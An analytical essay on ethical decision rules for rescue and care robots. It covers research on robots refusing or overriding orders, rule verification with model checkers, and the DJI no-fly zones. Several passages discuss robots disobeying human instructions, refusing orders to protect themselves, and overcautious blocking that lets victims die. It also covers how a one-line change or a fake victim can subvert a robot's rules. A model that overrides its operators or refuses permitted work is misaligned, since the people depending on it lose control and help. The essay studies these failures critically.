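A robot that can predict what will harm people can also use that prediction to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a guessing game. The arena floor had two buttons, one that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty. The robot had information about which was which, but the "human", again played by a second Nao robot, did not. The robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point at either button. Its software predicted the result of each action and scored it by how far the human (h)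 and the robot (r) would end up from the penalty button.

A single line of code turned these scores into the value that the robot tried to maximise:

- With the value set to h, the robot helped. If the human was heading for the wrong button, it waved its arms to point out the right one.
- With the value set to r, it competed. It went to the right button itself and blocked the human if she was going there too.
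- With the value set to −h, it did harm. If the human was heading for the right button, it pointed to the wrong one, and if she was already going wrong, it did nothing.

Each case ran only three times, but more runs would add little because the result follows directly from the code. The same change in a rescue robot like A would make it prefer the moves that are worst for the people near it.

Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, settings that users can adjust and, most of all, hackers. They conclude that these risks raise serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real robots where safety is critical. Hackers can misuse any robot, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ordinary robot is much harder to turn into a weapon than an ethical one, whose behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can target.

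Their reply is partly convincing, but leaving the rules out can also prevent rescues. A robot that has lost radio contact, and has no rule for exceptions, cannot save anyone in a forbidden area. One safeguard they discuss would cause the same problem, because the robot would confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and run without them if this failed. In a collapsed building with no signal, a rescue robot would then lose its life-saving rule when nobody could give it a new order.

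### A thousand simulated rescues

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) studied a case much closer to the flooded plant. A robot has orders to fetch one particular victim, but other people also need help and parts of the map are forbidden. The robots were only simulated, which let the researchers compare five designs on the same 1,000 random maps.

Each map was a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims, a safe haven in one corner and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. The user assigned one victim to the robot. The robot had to pick up each victim within 45 units of time or lose them, and it could carry two at once. A normal move took one unit. In one version of the experiment, a move into a hazard cell took six units. In the other, it took one unit but still counted as breaking a rule.

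The five designs, or agents, differ in what can make them change their plan. The last two columns give the share of runs in which each agent rescued its assigned victim:

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | No | No | No | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
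| Hazard-avoiding | No | Yes | No | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | No | Low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.812 | 0.811 |

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call the obedient agent "amoral", because it considers only its task, and the hazard-avoiding agent "deontic", a term for ethics based on duties.

The utilitarian agent looks for other victims within five cells. It compares its present situation with the one it would be in after picking up such a victim, using this formula:

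utility = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

If someone is four cells away over clear ground, picking them up adds 50 and takes 4 units of time, so utility rises by 46 and the agent makes the detour. The agent calculates utility only up to the pickup, so if the delay causes the assigned victim to die ten moves later, it doesn't count the 100 points for that death. This agent's poor record is therefore evidence against looking only a short way ahead. An agent that compared whole missions by the same formula might do much better.

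The dutiful agent makes a detour to another victim only if that victim is outside the hazard zones, the agent can still reach its assigned victim in time, and the detour would raise utility. It can make only one detour per mission. In an example from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, the user assigns a victim called John, and the agent passes near another called Sheila. Stopping for Sheila would make the agent too late for John, so it goes on to John and then picks up a third victim, Max. The combined agent, which doesn't require that it can still reach its assigned victim in time, stops for Sheila and is too late to save John.

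The dutiful agent abandons Sheila because the user named John. This can be a real loss in a single mission, but across all the missions, sticking to its assigned task did not lead to fewer rescues. When hazards added no extra time, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.540 victims per mission and the combined agent 1.361. The dutiful agent also rescued the most victims of all five agents when hazards did add time.

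### What the ban on hazard zones cost

When crossing hazards took extra time, the ban on entering them helped because it made up for a poor choice of route. The hazard-avoiding agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.3% of runs, compared with 72.6% for the obedient agent, which took the direct route without considering the delay. For example, a direct route of 25 moves, 5 of them into hazard cells, takes 20 + 30 = 50 time units, which is too long, while a clear detour of 31 moves arrives with time to spare. An agent that counted the time correctly would have taken the detour without any ban, and could still have crossed a hazard zone when that was the only way to arrive in time.

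The version without extra time shows the harm done by the ban alone. The obedient agent rescued its assigned victim every time, while the two agents that kept the ban without abandoning their task failed in 18.9% of runs (189 out of 1,000). If the robot moves only along rows and columns, no two cells on this grid are more than 38 moves apart, so a direct route would have reached every victim within the 45-unit deadline. The ban, or the way the software applied it, therefore accounts for all 189 failures. Entering a hazard zone had no bad effects in this version, so the ban benefited nobody.

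None of the five agents had an exception for saving a life. An agent with the rule "stay out unless you cannot otherwise reach the assigned victim in time" could have matched the obedient agent's perfect record and still stayed out of the hazard zones on most missions. The dutiful agent comes closest to what a rescue crew might want, but its ban on entering them is as absolute as the hazard-avoiding agent's, and it lost the same share of assigned victims.

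Many of the lost victims were probably inside the hazard zones. An agent that never enters a zone cannot pick up anyone there, and the five zones cover at most 80 of the 400 cells, or 20%, close to the 18.9% of victims lost. If so, the share lost because of the ban depends mainly on how much of the map is forbidden, and we can learn little from this result about real disasters. The simulation also leaves out the main reason for such bans, which is that entering a zone in a real plant might cause an explosion that kills others as well as the person the robot is trying to rescue.

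Some of the losses may come from the software rather than the ban itself. When the next move would enter a hazard zone, the hazard-avoiding agent replaces that move with a safer one and keeps the rest of its plan. For example, if the plan is to go north five times and the third move would enter a hazard zone, the agent steps east instead and then makes its last two moves north. It ends up one column east of the victim and one row short. The agent did reach most victims, so its software must often have handled such changes, but an agent that replanned its route after each change might have saved more people under the same ban.

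Because the agent looks only one move ahead, the ban is also stricter in practice than its description suggests. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe it as a preference for staying out of hazard zones when situations are "otherwise equivalent". This seems to allow an exception when entering a zone would save the victim, since a situation in which the victim lives is not equivalent to one in which the victim dies. But the agent compares only the results of its next move, and the victim is still alive after one move either way, so it never detects the difference that would justify going in.

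### Robots that refuse orders

These simulated agents build on earlier research into robots that refuse orders or depart from them. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts an order:

- Does it know how to do this?
- Is it physically able to?
- Can it do it now, given its other goals?
- Does its role oblige it to obey this person?
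- Would obeying break an ethical or social norm?

Few people would object to a robot refusing an order it cannot carry out. The last two questions are more controversial, and Briggs and Scheutz combine them in one rule. The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to pursue that goal and no principle permits it not to. The second condition would be redundant if permission only meant the absence of a contrary obligation. In their system, however, the obligation depends on who gives the order, while the robot is permitted to decline anything that could harm someone or itself.

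In one demonstration, a person orders a Nao robot standing at the edge of a raised surface to walk forward. The robot refuses and says that there is no support ahead, which it has detected by sonar. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it. This counts as an exception to the safety rule, so the robot walks off the edge when the person gives the order again.

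IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that this reverses the priority of Asimov's second and third laws, because the robot disobeys a human to protect itself. That would be a serious fault in a rescue robot, since almost any mission into a damaged building could harm it and it would have permission to decline nearly all of them. Its designers would have to limit the rule to harm to people, and would still need to compare the harm of obeying with the harm of refusing. The exception is also easy to abuse, since the promise alone changed the robot's behaviour.

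An article from the same laboratory on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, gives everyday examples of orders a robot should refuse, such as reversing a car when a dog is asleep behind it. Other cases depend on context, since a ball thrown out of a window may do no harm if it lands in a yard but may cause a crash if it lands in a busy street. The article says the laboratory's programs are still a long way from handling such examples.

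Refusals can also change what people do. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured cans. The robot had just built the red tower, and it protested when told to knock it down. Nearly everyone who hadn't left the red tower until last responded by sending the robot to a different tower. Many later came back to the red one, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before the robot had used up its limited number of refusals. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, so these results concern people's reactions, not a machine's judgement. They are encouraging if the robot is right to object, but a robot whose sensor has mistaken steam for gas might persuade an operator to give up a rescue that would have worked.

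### Departing from an order

In the flooded plant, the robot can save the second person only by doing something its orders forbid, so refusing an order is not enough. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses the term "intelligent disobedience" for both refusing orders and doing what they forbid. The concept is modelled on a guide dog, which will not lead its handler into the road when a car is coming, even if the handler tells it to.

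Mirsky describes five steps that a robot needs to go through. In the flooded plant they might go as follows:

1. The robot has a standing goal, which is to protect life.
2. It interprets its current orders, which are to bring out the named worker and keep out of the marked area.
3. It infers the plan behind the orders, for example that the crew wants it to take the worker out by the main corridor.
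4. It checks this plan against the standing goal and finds a conflict, because the plan leaves the second person behind.
5. It tries to resolve the conflict by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the order.

How far a robot should go in disobeying depends on how much autonomy it already has, which Mirsky rates on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, a robot vacuum cleaner might refuse to continue because a small animal is in its way. At level 4, where a robot acts freely within fixed limits, disobedience means breaking those limits. For example, a warehouse robot might take a route through a restricted safety zone in an emergency, or another robot might break through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. These are the closest cases to a rescue robot entering a forbidden area, but they are imaginary. Mirsky says that disobedience at this level is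 uncommon in current systems because it requires longer deliberation than they can manage.

### Can people predict a robot that may disobey?

The main practical objection is that a robot that may disobey is less predictable than one that obeys literally, so a crew has more trouble planning around it. Mirsky accepts that disobedience may reduce trust even when it turns out well, and that it makes responsibility for accidents harder to settle. Someone might also trick the robot into disobeying its own safeguards.

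Mirsky would therefore start with robots that fully share their team's goals, set clear boundaries on when they may act by themselves, and let designers control the thresholds for doing so. A crew can plan around a robot if they know it will enter a marked area only when it detects a person and no gas. But they still need to know what it has detected, so a robot is much easier to work with if it announces its decision before it moves.

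*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models refusal mathematically as a game in which a leader proposes actions and a follower either carries them out or blocks them. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but only the follower can tell harmful actions from harmless ones that do not reach it. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action, and loses a point for blocking a harmless one or carrying out a harmful one. Its best policy is to block harmful actions and carry out all others. The leader cannot always predict which proposals the follower will block, but it can rely on the follower to carry out any action that reaches the goal and to block any that would cause harm.

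The leader can rely on this only if the follower judges harm correctly. Suppose the follower believes an action has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking the action then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and obeying has an expected score of −p, so blocking is better when p is above one third. A follower with a poor sensor could therefore refuse often, even when the action is harmless and would reach the goal. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower makes no such mistakes and that its surroundings never change, and they acknowledge that neither assumption is realistic.

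The game can also fail through a "safety trap", a group of situations in which every harmless action leads to another situation in the group and no action reaches the goal. The leader can keep proposing actions and the follower can keep blocking the harmful ones, gaining a point each time, so nobody is harmed but the goal is never reached. If the goal is reachable from the start, the best strategies avoid the trap, because the leader can keep proposing actions that lead to the goal and the follower loses points by blocking them.

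In a rescue, a trap like this can kill someone. Blocking an action in the game changes nothing, but a victim's condition gets worse while the robot waits. If every way into the marked area carries some risk, a robot that scores points only for preventing harmful actions can stay at the boundary and refuse every order to enter while the person inside drowns.

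## How can a set of moral rules be tested, and what do the tests miss?

The robots in the experiments had faults that their designers found only by running them. With written rules, designers can find some faults earlier, by using software to search for situations in which the rules fail. The rules for the care robot that calls for help after a fall contain several such faults. Calinescu and colleagues start with three rules:

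- R1: at meal times, the robot tells the user within 10 minutes, or reminds them later if they are busy.
- R2: after a smoke alarm, it calls emergency support within two minutes.
- R3: after a fall, it calls within four minutes, but if the user does not assent, it must not call during that time.

Each rule looks reasonable by itself.

### Rules that contradict each other

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. R2 requires the robot to call by minute 3, but R3 forbids a call until minute 4, so the robot has to break one of them.

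Whether the rules clash depends on the timing. If the fall happens at minute 0 and the alarm sounds at minute t, R2 requires a call between t and t + 2, and R3 forbids any call between 0 and 4. The robot cannot obey both rules if the ban covers the whole time it has to call, which happens when t + 2 is at most 4, so the rules clash only if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by waiting for the ban to end and calling before minute 5, although almost no one would want that delay in a fire. In their explanation, Calinescu and colleagues describe a three-minute ban and a clash if the alarm sounds within those three minutes, but the rule in their table has a four-minute ban.

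Comparing the rules in pairs can reveal such clashes. The software turns each rule into a description of every sequence of events that the rule allows, with an event called "tock" marking each unit of time. A model checker, which automatically searches every state a model can reach, then combines two rules and looks for a sequence that leaves the robot with no permitted next step. For example, after a fall, a refusal, an alarm and two tocks, the robot must call before the next tock, but R3 still forbids the call. The same method finds redundant pairs, in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

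Calinescu and colleagues repair the rules by shortening the ban to one minute. The robot has two minutes to call after an alarm, so if the alarm follows the fall, the robot can always wait for the ban to end and still call in time. Adding an exception for smoke to R3 would be less reliable, because the robot checks a rule's conditions only when the rule is triggered, and the alarm may start after the fall.

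The repair still depends on the robot reacting promptly to an alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds first, the robot spends 90 seconds finishing another task, and the user then falls and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to make the call, but the new ban lasts 60. Calinescu and colleagues describe a robot in operation that gives the alarm priority over the ban. That priority would settle this case, but the revised rules do not include it.

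The two published methods treat this case differently. The pairwise method tests whether any robot could always obey both rules, and a robot that called immediately after every alarm would obey both. Feng and colleagues look for "situational conflicts," in which the robot has broken no rule so far but a new trigger makes a breach unavoidable. The 90-second delay leads to such a conflict.

Rules can also conflict when a person changes their mind. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) checked rules for a network of body sensors that monitors patients. If a patient restricted their consent while the system was tracking them outdoors, one rule required the tracking to continue and another forbade it, so the controller got stuck.

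The three rules for the forbidden area have a similar fault. Suppose the robot reaches the boundary, detects nobody and is banned from entering for ten minutes. Three minutes later it reaches the boundary at another point and detects a person inside. It must now enter within two minutes, but the ban has seven minutes left.

### Rules that forbid what the system is for

A set of rules can be free of contradictions and still prevent the robot from doing its job. To check for this, Feng and colleagues translate the whole set into logical formulas. R2, for example, becomes "for every alarm at time t, there is a call at some time u, where t ≤ u ≤ t + 2". They then add a formula describing something the robot must be able to do. A program called a satisfiability checker searches for a course of events that makes all the formulas true. If there is none, the rules are too restrictive.

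The care robot should be able to call for help when someone is unconscious. In Feng and colleagues' notation, designers could write this purpose as:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents) and (not userResponsive)
while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

No course of events satisfies both this and R3, which forbids the call without assent. The revised rule, R3', forbids the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent, and only for one minute.

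The original rules did not cover responsiveness, and nothing in the logic connects being unconscious with being unable to assent. Somebody had to think of the unconscious user before the software could confirm that the rules failed that user.

Feng and colleagues give another example in which the fault appears only when someone states a purpose. One rule requires a robot to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot can obey both. But if carers want it to stay for at least 30 minutes after a fall, it cannot, because the two rules together require it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

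*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that failed in a less obvious way. Its developers had programmed it to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The developers valued people's safety at 10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. During a fire at night, people could leave only if the lights were on. Switching them on and evacuating had a total value of 9, but the program did not evacuate the house, because having the lights on counted as a bad consequence and was the means of escape.

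Dennis and Fisher disagree with researchers who argue that a system is correct if the people it affects have approved its values. They object that many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem. The developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on, so that it is no longer the means of escape. A rescue robot could fail in the same way if its designers attached even a tiny penalty to being in a marked area. This principle would then forbid every rescue there, because being in the area is the means of reaching the victim.

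### Harms that no rule prevents

Designers can also use the satisfiability checker to look for harm that the rules allow. They describe something that should never happen, and the checker searches for a course of events that obeys every rule and still includes it. If it finds one, the rules are insufficient, and the example shows how the harm could happen.

For the care robot, one such harm would be calling emergency support against the wishes of a conscious user. R3' forbids the call for one minute, but no rule prevents it after that, so the robot could call at minute 2. The original ban protected the user's refusal for four minutes. The rule change made to handle the smoke alarm therefore protects the user's autonomy less, and designers might not notice this unless they ran the check again.

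This method can find only harms that somebody has described. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable set of circumstances. They list the question of when a rule set is sufficient as an open problem.

### What the checks found in nine systems

Feng and colleagues tested their method on nine systems, including a care robot, a forest-protection system and a program that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people, among them a lawyer, an ethicist, a psychologist and several engineers, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The software then searched for faults, and the people who had written the rules judged whether each one was real:

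| Fault | Real | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundant rule | 8 | 0 |
| Rules too restrictive | 2 | 0 |
| Harm not prevented | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 real faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The analysis took less than a minute for each system.

People had missed all of these faults in their own review. The conflicts were especially easy to miss because each depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system could measure. More than half of the faults were harms that no rule prevented, and every system had at least one such fault. People added a rule in 60% of the repairs and removed one in 10%. Rule sets therefore tend to grow during testing, and each new rule may conflict with the existing ones.

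The study had no control group, and the people who wrote the rules helped write the paper, though they worked separately from the method's developers. The software also misses some conflicts between rules. It checks whether other rules block a response at the moment that response is triggered, so it can overlook cases where obeying one rule later triggers another that the robot cannot obey.

People also have to understand the test results. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, tested a new version of the tool with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. When rules conflicted, the old version showed the value of every condition, while the new one showed only the values of conditions in the conflicting rules. With the new version, the four took on average 43% less time to resolve a conflict and 52% less to deal with a harm the rules didn't prevent.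 They worked on different systems with each version, and the new one also autocompleted words, so the clearer reports may not explain the whole difference. The tool also lists rules that might need changing to prevent a harm, but this helped less when the list was long.

### A program that breaks its own rules

A sound set of rules still has to match what the robot's program does. Calinescu and colleagues imagine that the care robot's engineers have accidentally let it finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. Software compares a model of the robot's program with R3 and returns a sequence of events that breaks the rule. The relevant part is:

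```
HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients,
tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport
```

Each tock is a minute. The robot keeps fetching ingredients for three minutes after the fall and makes the call after five, one minute late. The engineers can use the sequence to find and correct the delay. Once the model passes, other tools can generate the robot's code from it, which avoids errors that hand-coding could introduce.

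Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues often check the program itself instead of a separate model. Their programs are agents that store beliefs (information the program treats as true), goals and intentions. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), their checker analyses the code that the agent will run. The check happens before the mission, so it does not slow the robot down.

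### The robot and the hole, on a grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used this checker on Winfield's design for a robot that keeps others out of a hole. They had to rewrite the program. Because the checker needs a finite number of states, they also replaced the arena with a 25-square grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

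The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove a narrower property for each human. If the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in.

The property was true, but it did not guarantee that the robot would save everyone it could, because it did not cover the robot's mistaken first move. That move always took the robot to the far corner, which was the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both humans were then in danger at the same time, the hole blocked the robot's path to one of them. The calculated probability of falling in was zero for one human and about 72% for the other.

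The grid also left out the main fault in Winfield's trials, where the robot lost time turning back and forth between two other robots. This could not happen in the grid because the robot could reach any square in one step.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the part of the program that chooses between actions, without any grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 cases in total. The program chose an action that put a human in the hole only if all the other actions did too.

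This result holds in any environment, but only if the program predicts the outcomes correctly. The program also looks just one action ahead, so it could still choose a harmless action that leaves it with only bad options.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a similar check on a program that uses Asimov's laws to choose between two or three tasks. The checker tried every possible comparison of the tasks under each law. The program chose a task that broke the Third Law only if every other task broke the First or Second. Dennis and Fisher note that the check verifies the program but does not validate Asimov's laws, because it cannot show that the laws match what people value.

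### An aircraft that may break the rules of the air

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied an unmanned aircraft that may break aviation rules to avoid something worse. A rescue robot that may enter a forbidden area is similar.

Earlier researchers had proved that a program controlling an aircraft always obeyed their encoding of the UK's Rules of the Air, according to *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020). But the full rules run to some 15,000 words and include ambiguous passages, so *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) considers it impractical to formalise the full set.

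The 2016 system is built on the assumption that the aircraft's normal behaviour is already acceptable, and it makes ethical choices only in exceptional circumstances. In those circumstances, a separate planner proposes several plans, each labelled with the principles it would break. Dennis and Fisher explain in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that these labels cover possible collisions and breaches of the Rules of the Air. The program then uses a ranking of the principles to choose between the plans.

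In one test, the aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The ranking treated harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. There were four possible landing sites:

- an empty field, which broke no principle;
- an empty public road, which risked damage to property;
- a field with overhead power lines, which also risked damage to property;
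- a field with people in it, which risked harming them.

The researchers checked every combination of available sites. They confirmed that the aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was unavailable, and that its other choices also matched what they wanted. They also proved more generally that the program chooses a plan that breaks a principle only if every other available plan is worse.

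"Worse" here means worse according to the labels and the ranking. If the planner labels a field as empty when children are playing behind a hedge, the aircraft may land there without violating the property. The proof also doesn't cover plans that the planner never proposed.

### A search that ends with the robot's beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, state such assumptions openly. They prove that the robot never believes that something bad happens, rather than trying to prove that nothing bad ever happens. Any claim about the real world needs further assumptions, which they add separately.

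One example is a robot that searches a collapsed building for a buried person. The building is a grid of nine squares, and the robot can detect the person only from the square the person is in. The checker gave the robot's program every possible pattern of detections and proved that if the robot never believes it has detected a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, Dennis and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

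1. Suppose the robot never detects the person. By the property above, it comes to believe that it has visited every square.
2. Assume that its beliefs about its position are always correct. Then it really has visited every square.
3. Assume that the person stays in one square. Then the robot has been in that square with them.
4. Assume that its sensor works perfectly. Then it must have detected them, which contradicts step 1.

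If the person can crawl from a square the robot has not searched to one it has, the argument fails at step 3.

A second robot in the example lifts rubble off the person once the searching robot has sent their position. The proof that this robot will come to believe the person is free assumes that every message arrives, which is a large assumption in a collapsed building. In another version, the lifting robot keeps working until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. Dennis and colleagues could prove only that it would form the intention to free the person, because the rubble might never be clear.

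### Why a proof cannot cover what the model leaves out

A model checker searches every state of a model, where each state is a list of values for the model's variables. Suppose a model of the flooded plant includes victimInside and explosionRisk but not water depth. A dry room and a flooded one are then the same state, so the checker cannot find a fault that occurs only in the flooded room. It also cannot detect that water depth is missing, because it examines only the model.

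An incorrect sensor reading causes a related problem. In the forbidden-area rules, victimInside is a value in the robot's memory. The checker can try both values and prove that the robot responds correctly to each, but this doesn't show that the stored value is accurate.

Designers could model the person separately from the sensor reading and allow the sensor to be wrong. But they could not then prove that the robot enters whenever someone is inside, because the checker would find a case where the sensor misses them. They would have to assume that the sensor is correct or accept a result that holds only with some probability. A robot that follows its rules perfectly will still leave behind one victim in ten if its sensor misses that many.

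Research on ethical robots has mostly avoided this difficulty. Dennis and Fisher (2018) found that the published case studies either used very simple methods to assess the situation or gave the robot the information it needed. De Sanctis and colleagues enforce the rules while the robot runs, which can stop a program from breaking them but still depends on what the robot detects.

### Five tests for the forbidden-area rule

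Crews therefore also need to test the robot with real objects, smoke and doors. The three forbidden-area rules require the robot to enter within two minutes if it detects a person and no explosion risk. If it detects nobody, or detects an explosion risk, it must stay out for ten minutes. The following tests assume that there is no explosion risk:

| Test | What the testers do | What the rules require |
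|---|---|---|
| False victim report | Put a warm pump in the area | Enter, if the robot mistakes the pump for a person |
| Victim lost from view | Hide a dummy with smoke after the robot has detected it | Enter, but also stay out if the robot reaches the boundary again and detects nobody |
| Closed exit | Shut the door behind the robot | Nothing, because no rule covers leaving |
| Two victims | Put two dummies far apart in the area | Enter, with no instruction about which to help |
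| Exception triggered on purpose | Put a heated dummy behind a locked door to make the robot open it | Enter, and so open the door for whoever is waiting |

Designers could find two of these problems without a robot. If they add a condition for whether the exit is open, they can search for a course of events in which the robot enters and cannot get out. If they add a second victim, they can search for one in which the robot never reaches that victim. To fix these problems, they might require a second way out before the robot enters and make it finish one rescue before starting another.

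The smoke test exposes a contradiction in the rules. It also raises the question of how long the robot should rely on an earlier detection, which only the crew can answer. A person who has disappeared behind smoke is probably still there, but may have left if they were walking towards another exit.

The pump and the heated dummy test the detector more than the rules. If the detector mistakes either for a person, the robot obeys its rules by going in. Repeating these tests gives only a rough estimate of how often the detector makes this mistake. Even if the robot passes 30 independent trials in a row, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

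The deliberate trigger is harder to test because an intruder can adapt. Once the robot ignores heated dummies, someone may try a recorded cry for help or lie down inside the boundary. The crew could require a second sign of life, such as movement or a voice, before the exception applies. This would exclude some false alarms, but an unconscious victim may not move or speak, so the testers would also need to check that the robot still enters for a warm, motionless, silent dummy.

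## What has happened when such rules were used outside the laboratory?

Real use can expose problems that nobody thought to test for. None of the rescue robots described so far has gone into a disaster and decided for itself whether to enter a forbidden area, so the nearest evidence comes from camera drones and driverless taxis. Only a few cases are well documented, and the manufacturers supplied much of the information about them. These cases can reveal unexpected faults, but they are a poor guide to how common those faults are, because the accounts seldom include how often the same rule worked.

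### Drones that refused to fly

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013. Leswing (2015) explains in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* that a drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas around places such as airports, prisons and power plants, and would not enter them. It also would not take off inside a restricted area, and it slowed down and hovered if a pilot flew it close to the edge of one, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. In late 2015 DJI released an update that added temporary restrictions, such as over forest fires, and let users with verified accounts unlock some areas themselves.

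In other areas, pilots had to apply to DJI and wait for its staff to review the request. The ban therefore had a defeater, but it applied only if DJI had issued a licence. The licence was a proxy for having a good reason to fly, and a poor one in an emergency, when a crew may have an excellent reason but no licence.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had faster procedures. Its automated system could approve some flights near airports instantly, and a support centre could issue emergency approvals where the automated system allowed no flights. Neither approval unlocked the drone. Asked on its website how to resolve this conflict for emergency flights, the FAA says it issues the approvals but does not dictate DJI's terms of service. Pilots could legally break some rules in an in-flight emergency, but this did not help if the drone would not take off.

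Emergency services could ask DJI to lift the restrictions in advance. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance* is a template letter that agencies in Colorado can use to request this for all their drones statewide. An agency that obtained this release would not have to apply in the middle of a search, but the restrictions would also be off when there was no emergency. A slow process for granting exceptions therefore gives people a reason to switch off the whole rule beforehand.

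### From a block to a warning

DJI ended the block in the United States in January 2025. It announced that its flight apps would replace the company's own zones with FAA data, and would warn pilots near restricted airspace instead of stopping them (DJI, 2025). It had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

In a second post, DJI argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and that no regulator had required such blocks in over a decade. It said that having to apply twice delayed public safety agencies, and that its map of the airspace around airports did not always match the FAA's. DJI also described the zones as a tool for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with preventing a drone from taking off.

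DroneXL reports that Wayne Baker, DJI's public safety integration director, gave the example in an interview of an autistic child missing in bad weather, when the searchers had no time to deal with permissions. DJI had no documented case of a delay causing a death. It cited more than 1,000 drone rescues since 2013, but this figure shows only that drones are useful in rescues, not how many rescues the block delayed.

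Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, opposed the change. He said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic blocking had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and warned that removing it could have an enormous impact, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Less than a week before the announcement, a DJI drone had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) reports that the drone, which weighed less than 250 grams, damaged a wing and temporarily grounded the aircraft.

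The collision shows why crews want forbidden areas over disasters, but it is weak evidence for keeping the block, because the block was still in place and DJI's software did not prevent the collision. The FBI told reporters that the drone appeared to have violated temporary flight restrictions. The collision also shows a weakness in relying on the operator's responsibility, because investigators first have to find the operator. Most drones must broadcast an identity signal, but pilots can switch it off on models this light, and this drone may not have been transmitting one.

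Any lives lost because a flight was blocked, and any collisions prevented by a block, are hard to count. When a search starts late, nobody knows whether an earlier flight would have found the person alive, and when a block prevents a collision, there is nothing to report. DJI said there was no evidence of increased risk in the European Union after the change there, but it gave no figures, so it is still unclear whether the change has made flying more dangerous. Researchers could test this better by comparing near-misses per flight in countries with and without the block during 2024, because DJI did not change every country at once. Belgium, Germany and France were among the first in January 2024, Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025.

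Instead of a block or a warning, DJI could in principle have let an FAA approval unlock the drone automatically. This would have removed the need for the second application without leaving the decision to every hobbyist.

DJI could replace the block with a warning because a pilot was at the controls to make the decision, but a robot working alone has nobody to warn. For times when the robot in the flooded plant loses its radio link, its designers have to choose between a ban and an exception that the robot applies by itself.

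### San Francisco without traffic lights

Other systems can ask a person for help, but this can fail too. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was operating hundreds of driverless taxis there. Fortune reports that some stopped at dark lights and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. One resident counted five at the intersection outside his home. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

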